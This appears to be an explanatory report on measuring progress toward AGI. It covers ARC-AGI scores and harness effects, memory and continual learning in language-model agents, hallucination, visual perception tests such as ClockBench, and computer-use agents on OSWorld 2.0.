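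The contest entries ran with limited computing power and on a different private set, so the early results for the first two versions are only roughly comparable with the later ones.

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult the longest. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of operations that its programmers had written by hand. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. Language models became far larger and more knowledgeable over those years, but this barely helped. Scores rose when systems began to do more work on each puzzle, either by training briefly on its examples or by writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. ARC Prize reports that in March 2026 the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without such reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that stored knowledge and reasoning can vary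 separately in machines, as they do in people.

ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months. At its release, the best score was below 1% under both the original and revised scoring. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the original scores, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 0.37% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 third at 0.25%. Those scores compared models with the second-best of ten human players. The April revision uses a more typical player, and Opus 4.6 comes first with 0.50%. In games of five levels, a model could get that score by finishing only the first level, at human speed, in one game out of thirteen.

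The claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

### What the harness contributed

Part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

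In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own system for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra's best scores on the private games were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

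Many reports, including one by the technology site TNW, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW later corrected this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, because the two figures come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

How much a harness helps can vary widely between games. Researchers at Duke University built one for Opus 4.6 while looking at a few of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. The harness contained strategies that people had worked out, and those strategies did not transfer.

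The Provider Adapter preserves what the model itself has worked out. Chollet makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out any harness built for the benchmark, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the tester reports them along with the cost. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* relays warnings that Astra's results depend on "heavy prompt optimization". ARC Prize's description of the adapter doesn't support this, as it mentions no advice on how to play. Memory within a task better explains the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores.

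The harness cannot explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, because both scores come from the standard set-up. That set-up did change slightly when ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8. According to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize began using the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, and it did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost. But Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with the new prompt, so the prompt can't account for much of the later rise.

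### Practice on similar puzzles

Training on similar puzzles is harder to rule out. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, a puzzle the model has never seen may still be close to one it has practised. The model would then be like Ben, who can add up any run of numbers because he has learned a formula.

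ARC Prize believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it found that the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The benchmark uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI. The model therefore knew the format well, but this doesn't show that it had practised the rules. The evidence is more direct for an earlier model, o3-preview, which was the first version of OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize's *analyzing o3 with arc agi* reports OpenAI's statement that the model's training included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

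ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to make this harder. It published only 25 games and gave the private ones largely different mechanics. But it had already previewed the format in July 2025, and any developer can build similar games.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes an independent test of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The test used Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. One would expect these results if Opus 5 had practiced on this type of game, though Witness is one person's benchmark and can't show what Anthropic trained on.

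### How ARC Prize interprets the gains

ARC Prize sees reasoning in the recent results. It credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, and it calls Astra a "step-function change" in what the leading models can do. Its evidence includes the notes Astra wrote while playing, which described each unfamiliar game in a compact code of Astra's own. The code recorded where the objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

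The other part is the number of actions. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes those who gave up. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after learning to win, and it acknowledges that Astra's results proved this wrong.

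It does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect, which is rarely true outside a game. Results since then also suggest that ARC-AGI-3 can no longer distinguish between the leading models. In October and November 2026, two Google models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all scored above 97%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%. ARC Prize's list does not give the harness for these scores, so they can't be compared directly with Astra's 62.7%.

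The private games make it very unlikely that Astra was recalling solutions. They are weaker evidence that it was reasoning rather than applying a practised method, because the action count covers only one part of Chollet's formula, experience within the game. It leaves out priors, which for a model include every similar game in its training data. A person with no practice and a model trained on a million similar games could finish a level in the same number of moves, and the person would still score much higher under Chollet's formula.

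ARC Prize itself argued a few months before Astra that models reason well only in fields where they have plenty of knowledge and where their answers could be checked automatically during training, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way. This probably overstates the difference, since people also reason better about things they know. But if the argument is even partly right, a model's reasoning score depends on its training in a way that a person's does not, and a high score on puzzles is weak evidence about its reasoning in other fields.

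Astra's results most likely come from a mixture of reasoning and practice. It works out rules it was never given, which is more than applying a formula, but it may have had a great deal of practice at inferring rules. Testing it on games as unfamiliar as the harder ones in Witness would show how much its results depend on that practice.

### A test of stored knowledge

Humanity's Last Exam tests stored knowledge much more than ARC-AGI does. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in January 2025, with questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. One published question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A person can't work out the answer from core knowledge and has to either know the anatomy or look it up.

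Most adults can make progress on an ARC-AGI puzzle, but even a professor would fail most of Humanity's Last Exam, because almost all of it lies outside any one person's field. In Chollet's terms, the exam rewards priors, so a model's score could rise because the model reasons better or just because it was trained on more text about subjects such as anatomy.

The exam's total score reflects both knowledge and reasoning. Mathematics is its largest subject, and many of the math questions take several steps of reasoning even for someone who knows all the relevant theorems. Scores at release were all below 10%, partly because the exam's makers had removed questions that the leading models of the time could answer.

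A tester could better separate reasoning from stored knowledge by giving the model the facts it needs. If a model fails the hummingbird question but answers it correctly when given an anatomy textbook, it lacked knowledge. If it has every theorem it needs and still can't finish a proof, the problem is more likely to be reasoning.

### One kind of efficiency or several

Chollet wanted to measure how little experience a system needs to learn something, which researchers often call sample efficiency. His formula turns it into a single number, and ARC Prize does the same with ARC-AGI-3, where one score covers exploring, modelling the game, choosing a goal and planning. It is disputed whether this number describes one ability.

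The argument for treating these steps as one ability is that they depend on each other. A player who explores badly will have a poor model of the game, and so will plan badly. Chollet also thinks researchers can use a definition as a target only if it gives a single measure.

Any set of numbers has an average, even if the numbers have nothing in common. Chollet's formula applies only to a chosen range of tasks with chosen values, so a different choice could reverse the ranking of two systems. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that.

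Efficiency also depends on which resource one counts. Chollet lists computing power, time, energy and risk as alternatives to information. Astra used about half as many actions as people, but its best run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

The scores are mixed evidence on whether a single ability explains performance on both the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and the games of ARC-AGI-3. The newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do well on both, as they would if they relied on a single ability. However, Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines, got 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. This gap may exist because learning a rule from examples that someone else has chosen is a different ability from finding out what to try. It may also exist because Inkling had more practice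 with the puzzles, or a harness that discarded its reasoning. To settle the question, researchers would have to teach many systems several unrelated skills, with equal preparation for each, and see whether the systems that learned one skill quickly also learned the others quickly.

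## Memory within a task and across time

Much of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from whether the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning. The model needed that memory only until the end of a game. A person in a job also has to remember what they learned last week. Remembering across weeks is a different ability from remembering within a task, and a system can be excellent at one and very poor at the other.

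### The three memory functions in a language model

A language model's working memory is mainly its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. The window's size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can hold hundreds of pages, but its contents are gone when the conversation ends.

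Long-term storage happens mainly during training, which puts a great deal of information into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers usually leave the weights fixed after that, so nothing a user tells the model changes them. In a deployed system, the harness can still save new information outside the model, in files or a database, and later copy parts of it back into the context window.

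When a model retrieves information from its weights instead of looking it up, it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. One test question from Hendrycks and colleagues is how Napoleon won his South African campaign. He never fought there, and a model with good retrieval would point that out.

| Function | Part of the system | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Context window | The model overlooks an instruction from earlier in the conversation |
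| Long-term storage | Weights, during training; files and databases, during use | The user has to repeat yesterday's correction |
| Retrieval | Recall from the weights; search of the files | The model invents a fact, or the search misses the right note |

The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* observes that models have two very large memories, the weights and the context window, but no pathway from the context window to the weights. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means continuing to improve from experience after training without losing earlier knowledge.

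All 10 storage points in the AGI Score depend on remembering something after a delay, such as a user's preference, the ending of a story or a shopping list. GPT-5 got none of these points. Its retrieval points all came from fluency tasks, such as listing uses for a pencil, and it got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations.

### Why most benchmarks cannot reveal a storage deficit

Most benchmarks start each question in a fresh context. Suppose two systems each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but only one can learn from corrections. The test doesn't show this difference because nobody corrects either system and the harness clears the context window after each question. To see the difference, an examiner would have to correct their mistakes, wait, and then ask new questions to which the corrections apply. The system that can learn from corrections might now score 80, while the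 other would score about 60 again.

Standard evaluations start the model afresh on each question so that its score doesn't depend on the order of the questions. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that this makes learning between attempts impossible. Repeating a test therefore can't show whether the model learns from experience.

Some newer benchmarks preserve the order of tasks or events. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several, including SWE-Bench-CL, which arranges software problems from the same project in a sequence, and FutureSim, which tests forecasting as news is released in chronological order. The paper's own test gives an agent, a model that can take actions with tools, a series of machine-learning research projects and measures whether work on earlier projects changes how the agent starts, explores and finishes the next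 one.

### A month of learning on the job

Suppose Maria starts a job checking supplier invoices for a furniture maker. On her first day, her manager tells her to record the date an invoice arrived, not the date printed on it, and she does so from then on. In the second week she learns that the finance director wants disputed amounts at the top of every report. By the third week she has noticed that her colleagues approve small delivery charges from one timber supplier without asking. Nobody told her this and no document mentions it. After a month she needs far fewer corrections, and she couldn't list everything she has learned.

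A model with fixed weights does not change over the month, so it must be given anything it needs from earlier days as text each time it handles an invoice. The table below uses invented figures to compare four ways of doing this. The job produces 20,000 tokens of emails, invoices and corrections a day for 20 days, and the system handles 30 invoices a day, each in a new conversation. The token counts exclude the tokens used to write the notes.

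| What the system carries forward | Tokens reread in the month | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | It repeats each mistake until someone corrects it again |
| The whole history | 114 million | It overlooks a correction buried in a long text |
| A summary of 2,000 tokens | 1.1 million | The summary leaves out a detail or a reason |
| Five notes found by search, 1,000 tokens in all | 0.6 million | The search misses the relevant note |

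Maria reads about 400,000 tokens in the month, most of them once. The system that keeps its whole history processes 285 times as many, because it rereads everything for each invoice. Developers can lower the price by storing and reusing part of the processing of repeated text. But by the twentieth day, the model still has to find the one correction that matters in 380,000 tokens of history for each invoice.

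A summary takes much less compute, but it loses information. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which replacing a long history with a summary, called compaction, lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some of the rules the model was supposed to follow. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes the same problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

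Search costs the least, but it is more likely to miss something when a task depends on several notes. If it finds each relevant note 95% of the time and an invoice depends on four of them, it finds all four only about 81% of the time.

The timber supplier's delivery charges are the hardest case because no message states the rule for calculating them. The system has to compare several old invoices, infer the rule and write it down before it can summarise or search for it.

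### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like these "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. One is to use a long context window in place of long-term storage, for example by loading an entire codebase into it. They object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

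The other is to have the system search external documents and add what it finds to the context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In their view this hides both the model's unreliable recall from its weights and its lack of a continually updated memory of its own experience. Anyone who mistakes these contortions for the real abilities will misjudge when AGI will arrive. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be an added module that continually adjusts the weights.

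The opposing view is that a machine need not remember the way a person does. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that long contexts and stored notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Updating the weights during use also has serious problems. A day's work contains very little useful training data, so the update either changes hardly anything or causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses what it learned earlier. Tablan and colleagues add that every update would need new evaluations and safety checks.

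People use notes too, and nobody would say that a doctor who consults a patient's file has no memory. Google DeepMind's framework is consistent with counting notes as memory, since it tests systems together with their built-in tools. If notes let a system handle invoices as well as Maria does after a month, her employer has little reason to care where the memory is stored. Even the storage tasks in the AGI Score don't clearly exclude notes. When a grader asks for yesterday's shopping list, a system that saved the list in a file could pass.

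The contortion argument is stronger for learning than for recall. The blog post *Continual Learning* distinguishes storing experiences from getting better because of them, for instance by applying what was learned on one task to another. The doctor gets more from the file than a first-year student would, because years of practice have changed how she reads it.

Patel compares the way users have to teach a language model to a saxophone lesson. A student tries to play, makes a mistake, and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the instructions and tries to play. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become.

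This is convincing for the saxophone, where most of the skill cannot be put into words, but less so for invoices. A model that reads "approve delivery charges under £50 from this supplier" can follow the rule without practice. The hard part is discovering the rule and later finding the note that records it.

### Tests of agents that keep notes

Tablan and colleagues tested this kind of memory on customer service for a simulated bank. In each of the benchmark's 97 tasks, an agent talks with a customer played by another model, and it succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. The agent starts without the bank's rules and has to find them by searching about 700 policy documents.

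The agent went through the full set of tasks four times. In the baseline condition, it kept nothing between attempts. In the second, it learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a short rule. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

Right-or-wrong feedback raised the success rate of Mistral Large, an open model, to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. These averages include first attempts, when the agent had no lessons from the same task, so success rates on later attempts were higher. After solving a task with only right-or-wrong feedback, Mistral Large solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time.

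The gains are large, but the test favoured notes. The same tasks came back, so an agent that had received the correct actions mainly had to recognise the situation and repeat them, whereas Maria's invoices differ from day to day. Even so, Mistral Large solved only 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory when it was given corrections. It failed the other 62 every time, despite having received the answers. The feedback was also always correct, which is unusual at work. All three authors are employed by The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

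They also gave each model the notes written during the other's attempts. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points with Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose by 6.6 points with Mistral's. The models were in a similar position to Patel's music students, who have only their predecessors' instructions, but here the method partly worked. Banking rules are much easier to put into words than saxophone technique. The result also suggests that models have an advantage over people, since any number of copies of a model can read the same note.

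The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to Maria's month. More than 50 specialists helped create its tasks, which are based on professional work and have five levels each. Later levels build on earlier ones, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. Feedback and the chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. The best system passed 47.7% of levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks.

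The best system's results don't show whether it was learning. A system that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would get nearly the same result, clearing about 46% of all levels and finishing about 24% of tasks. The best system may instead have learned while the levels became harder, which could also keep its pass rate steady. The 5.3-point gain is more direct evidence of learning, but it is small, and part of it may come from having another try.

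*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) can separate a model's ability from the contribution of its memory. Agents play unfamiliar games over repeated episodes. For three of its eleven models, the benchmark tests several ways of keeping experience between episodes and compares them with discarding everything after each episode.

Some companies already use agents with this kind of memory. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a scheduled process that reviews its agents' past sessions and writes the lessons into plain-text notes. According to the website Glasp, the legal AI company Harvey reported that its agents' task-completion rate rose about sixfold in tests once they could carry workarounds from one session to the next. That figure means little without the starting rate, since a rise from 2% to 12% and a rise from 15% to 90% are both sixfold.

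### Attempts to change the weights

Other researchers are trying to put new information into a model's weights. In November 2026, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported on one such method, Synapse, from the Georgia Institute of Technology. The researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as a typhoon in Japan and a World Cup won by Brazil, so that the answers could not have been in any model's original training data. Synapse uses one model to write practice articles, questions and sample answers about these events, and trains another model on them.

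After this training, Llama 3.1 answered 73.7% of questions about the events correctly, compared with 63.3% for one of the best alternative methods. Gemma 3 got 79.1%, compared with 53.7%. But the models were sometimes worse at exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and ordinary search worked better for these. The researchers have not yet tested Synapse with a continuous stream of real news.

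The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a more unusual experiment, in which researchers at six American universities let an open model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights and gave it graded practice problems in mathematics. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The main purpose of continual learning is to accumulate gains, but each session started again from the original weights, so these gains did not carry over. The newspaper found no independent replication.

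The weights of some deployed systems do change. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory sells a platform that automatically retrains an open model on feedback it collects from a customer's work. Its customers include Harvey and Nvidia. Companies pay for this, so regular retraining is practical for some of them, but that doesn't show how well the retrained models learn.

### False recollections

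A model must also recall stored information correctly. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of very specific factual questions that a model must answer without the internet. A good model declines to answer when it is unsure. A model that knows 50 of 100 answers could decline the other 50 questions or make up answers to them, and counting only correct answers would give it the same score either way.

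GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions. Anthropic's Claude models of the time did this much less often, though still more often than people. Khoja and Hiscott concluded that ordinary engineering could probably solve the problem. These results are from 2025 and should not be applied to the models of late 2026.

Memory written during use creates another kind of false recollection. *So findest du heraus, was ChatGPT über dich weiß*, a guide to ChatGPT's memory from the Austrian newspaper Heute, gives two examples. ChatGPT may record a user who spends a week looking up repair instructions as a keen handyman, and one who searches for places near a holiday destination as living there. A true note can also become false. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore and still gets Singapore restaurants after going home.

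Errors like these can do more damage than a single hallucination, because the system reuses the note in later conversations. Tablan and colleagues reduced this risk by letting their agents save notes only after a task was over and the result was known.

### Whether the zero for storage still holds

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storage in October 2025, although ChatGPT already had a memory. They either scored the model without this memory or judged the memory too weak to count. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT could save short notes from April 2024, mostly when a user asked it to. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that also drew on past conversations. Since June 2026, a new version of that process has combined many conversations into one summary and updated it over time, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip.

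OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory for recall of facts about the user, adherence to the user's preferences and whether the information is current. According to AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*, the score for factual recall rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. These are OpenAI's tests of its own product, and a fact such as which camera someone owns is far easier to store than the unwritten rules of a job.

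A storage score of zero no longer describes what deployed systems can recall about a user. A grader who allowed the built-in memory would probably give ChatGPT some of the 10 storage points, most likely for applying a user's preferences. The 3 points for word-for-word recall would be harder to get because ChatGPT keeps summaries of what seems relevant, not every detail, according to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*. Zero is still about right for a model with fixed weights and no external memory. Learning a whole job is in between, since agents with notes improve, but the *Continual Learning Exam* found only modest gains on long professional assignments.

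### Forecasts and the value of learning on the job

Whether notes count as storage also affects forecasts of AGI. Khoja and Hiscott expected most of the abilities missing from GPT-5 to come from ordinary engineering, except storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough about as large as OpenAI's first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the AGI Score, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on it by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030.

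In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast. He restated it as a score of at least 95, with the same probabilities and dates. Storage is worth 10 of the 100 points, so a model would need at least half of them to reach 95.

*Continual Learning* argues that nobody can forecast an ability whose score is zero and shows no trend. This objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because ChatGPT's recall scores form a rough trend for memory based on notes, though there are only three results, all from one company. Learning through the weights has no comparable series of scores, so anyone who counts only that as storage still has little basis for a forecast.

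Patel is more concerned with jobs than with test scores. He spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast and rated June 2025's models 5 out of 10 on simple language tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. When he corrected a model's paragraphs in an essay, its suggestions got better, but the improvement was gone by the end of the session. He still hired people because they kept what they learned. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

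Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on the podcast that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years.

They disagree about whether training data collected in advance can replace learning on the job. Such data might be enough for work that thousands of firms do in the same way, such as checking the arithmetic on an invoice. It is less likely to cover what Maria learned about the timber supplier, which is true at one firm and may change next year. Patel estimated his 25% from his own experience and did not measure how many jobs depend on knowledge like hers.

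He thought there was a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI system would learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work. He expected such a system to be far more valuable than earlier ones, because copies doing different jobs could pool what they had learned. He also expected companies to release an incomplete version of this ability first, and the note-keeping systems of 2026 fit that description.

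## Perception and processing speed

An AI system that works at a computer also has to see what is on the screen and sometimes act before the screen changes. On the AGI Score, GPT-5 got 10 of the 20 points for sight and hearing and 3 of the 10 points for speed.

### Recognising an object and reasoning about space

Hendrycks and colleagues score recognising objects, such as identifying a zebra, separately from spatial reasoning, such as working out which flat pattern of squares folds into a given cube. Of the 10 points for visual processing, 4 are for perception, 3 for generating images and video, 2 for visual reasoning and 1 for spatial scanning, which includes finding a path through a maze. GPT-5 got 2 points each for perception and generation, and none for visual reasoning or spatial scanning.

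A text-only test misses both abilities, because whoever writes the question has already described what the model would otherwise have to see. Suppose a tester writes that a clock's short hand is just before the 3 and its long hand points at the 10. A model that knows how clocks work can answer 2:50. Given a photograph instead, it has to find the hands, tell them apart and judge their angles before it can use that knowledge.

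GPT-5's hearing scores were similarly split. It got all 4 points for transcribing speech, which required it to match people's error rates of about 6% of words in clean recordings and 13% in harder ones. But it got no points for handling the individual sounds of words, rhythm or judging musical notes. Some of the tests of word sounds use invented words such as "plimf", which a listener can't guess from context. GPT-5 also didn't get the point for natural conversation, which requires replying without long delays.

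### Clocks, charts and video

In March 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, read analogue clocks correctly about half the time, compared with about 90% for people, according to *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. The chapter's highlights give the model's score as 50.1%, but its main text and Stanford HAI's web page give 50.6%.

*Visual Reasoning Benchmark* describes ClockBench, which has 180 clock designs and four questions about each. The first question requires the model to read the time or report that the hands show an impossible one. The other three require it to add or subtract some time, turn one hand by a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone.

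When models got the time wrong, they were typically off by one to three hours, while people were off by three minutes. Confusing the two hands would produce errors of hours rather than minutes. At 2:50, for example, swapping them gives about 10:14, more than four hours out. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (2025), Fu, González and colleagues tested whether extra training would fix the problem. According to Stanford HAI's summary, training on 5,000 artificial clock images helped with familiar styles but not with real photographs, distorted dials or thinner hands. Models that confused the hands also became worse at judging where each one pointed.

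Training data probably contributes as well. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows, likely because clocks in advertisements usually show that time. In its tests of other instruments, GPT-5 read 26 amps on a meter that showed 20, while the smaller GPT-5 Mini got the right answer, apparently by guessing.

Clock reading has improved quickly. The Decoder reported that the best model scored 13.3% when ClockBench came out in 2025, and the March 2026 figure may already be out of date. Two recent papers used newer models to read clocks drawn by image generators. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) used models from OpenAI and Anthropic as independent readers and accepted a result when both agreed. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) combined two general models with a specialised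 clock reader. Researchers would have little reason to use the models this way if they were still wrong half the time, but this is weaker evidence than a new ClockBench score would be. On the AGI Score, a model gets no points for visual reasoning unless it scores above 80% on ClockBench and on four other tests.

Results on other visual tests vary widely. GPT-5.4 High also led CubeBench, a test of spatial reasoning, with 66.7%, according to an April 2026 newsletter by Doroshenko. On *DAYJOB*, Surge AI reports scores from its own test of reading professional charts, such as survival curves and contour maps. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had already scored 88.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with diagrams and tables, where the best human experts score 88.6%. Subject knowledge helps with many of those questions,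 so a model can score high on a test with pictures despite poor spatial reasoning.

Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which researchers gave Veo 3, Google DeepMind's video generator, pictures with written instructions and examined more than 18,000 of the resulting videos. Veo 3 could simulate floating objects and solve some mazes without specific training, though specialised models still did better on most individual tasks. Generating a plausible video is different from understanding an existing one. Hendrycks and colleagues test understanding by asking whether a scene is physically possible, and they require a score above 85% on a benchmark of such scenes.

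### How a misread screen breaks an office task

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests perception as part of computer work. It has 108 tasks on a real desktop, with 31 purpose-built websites for services such as email, banking and team chat. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The agent receives screenshots and responds with clicks, typing or code. In one task, it files an expense claim by reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an email account, comparing them with bank charges and filling in an old web form.

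Suppose that in a similar task a receipt is for $186.40, but the agent reads the 8 as a 3. Company rules require a manager's approval for anything over $150. The agent concludes that $136.40 needs no approval and submits the claim, which the finance department rejects. More reasoning about the rules would not have helped, because the agent applied them correctly to the wrong number. Comparing the receipt with the bank statement would have exposed the mistake, but agents in the OSWorld 2.0 tests spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors.

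In one test, an agent failed because it was too slow to close a pop-up that kept moving around a travel-booking site. It correctly identified the close button in a screenshot and decided to click it, but the button had moved by the time it clicked. People close such pop-ups easily. Of the tasks that would take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard.

Other tasks required more precise vision. Given an engineering drawing of a bracket, agents read the dimensions and built a model that looked right but had the wrong geometry. In a video-editing task, they worked from still frames and lost the timing of the transitions.

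Agents failed less often because of perception errors than because they lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed instead of asking the user, or skipped the final check. GPT-5.5 also avoided much of the visual work by spending 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, which was efficient but worked less well when a requirement appeared only on the screen.

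### Full completion and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The main score counts only tasks the agent completes in full, while the partial score also gives credit for checkpoints passed in unfinished tasks. The first three rows below are from June 2026, and the last is from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), published in August.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Score with partial credit | Tokens written per task |
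|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 135,000 |

In June, Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the tasks but scored 54.8% with partial credit. The two scores can differ this much because an unfinished task can still earn credit. For example, an expense claim with one wrong amount may pass most of its checkpoints. Opus 4.8 earned about 43% of the available credit, on average, on the tasks it did not finish. A later score of 72.6% also includes partial credit, so it is comparable to the 54.8% and doesn't, on its own, show how many tasks the system finished.

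Later results may also come from different test conditions. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses only the 82 tasks that run offline, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent a command line as well as control of the mouse and keyboard.

### What processing speed means for a machine

Tests of human processing speed use tasks that almost everyone could do correctly with enough time, such as scanning a page for every letter "a", comparing two lists to find names that don't match, or pressing a key as soon as a light comes on. Because people make few mistakes, they differ mostly in how long they take.

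Hendrycks and colleagues adapt these tests into ten tasks worth 1 point each. A model earns a point if it is at least as fast as an average well-educated adult, including any time it spends thinking. GPT-5 got three points, for reading, writing and arithmetic. It missed the points for scanning, comparison, reaction time and using a mouse, partly because it was slow with images and sound. Its speed score therefore partly measures perception again.

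The larger problem is that a model has no single speed. The time it takes to answer depends on the network, on how long it needs to process the question, and on how many tokens it writes, including its private reasoning. This invented example covers only the writing:

| Set-up | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens | Tokens per second | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0 | 200 | 100 | 2 seconds |
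| Long reasoning | 12,000 | 200 | 100 | 122 seconds |
| Long reasoning, faster hardware | 12,000 | 200 | 400 | 30.5 seconds |

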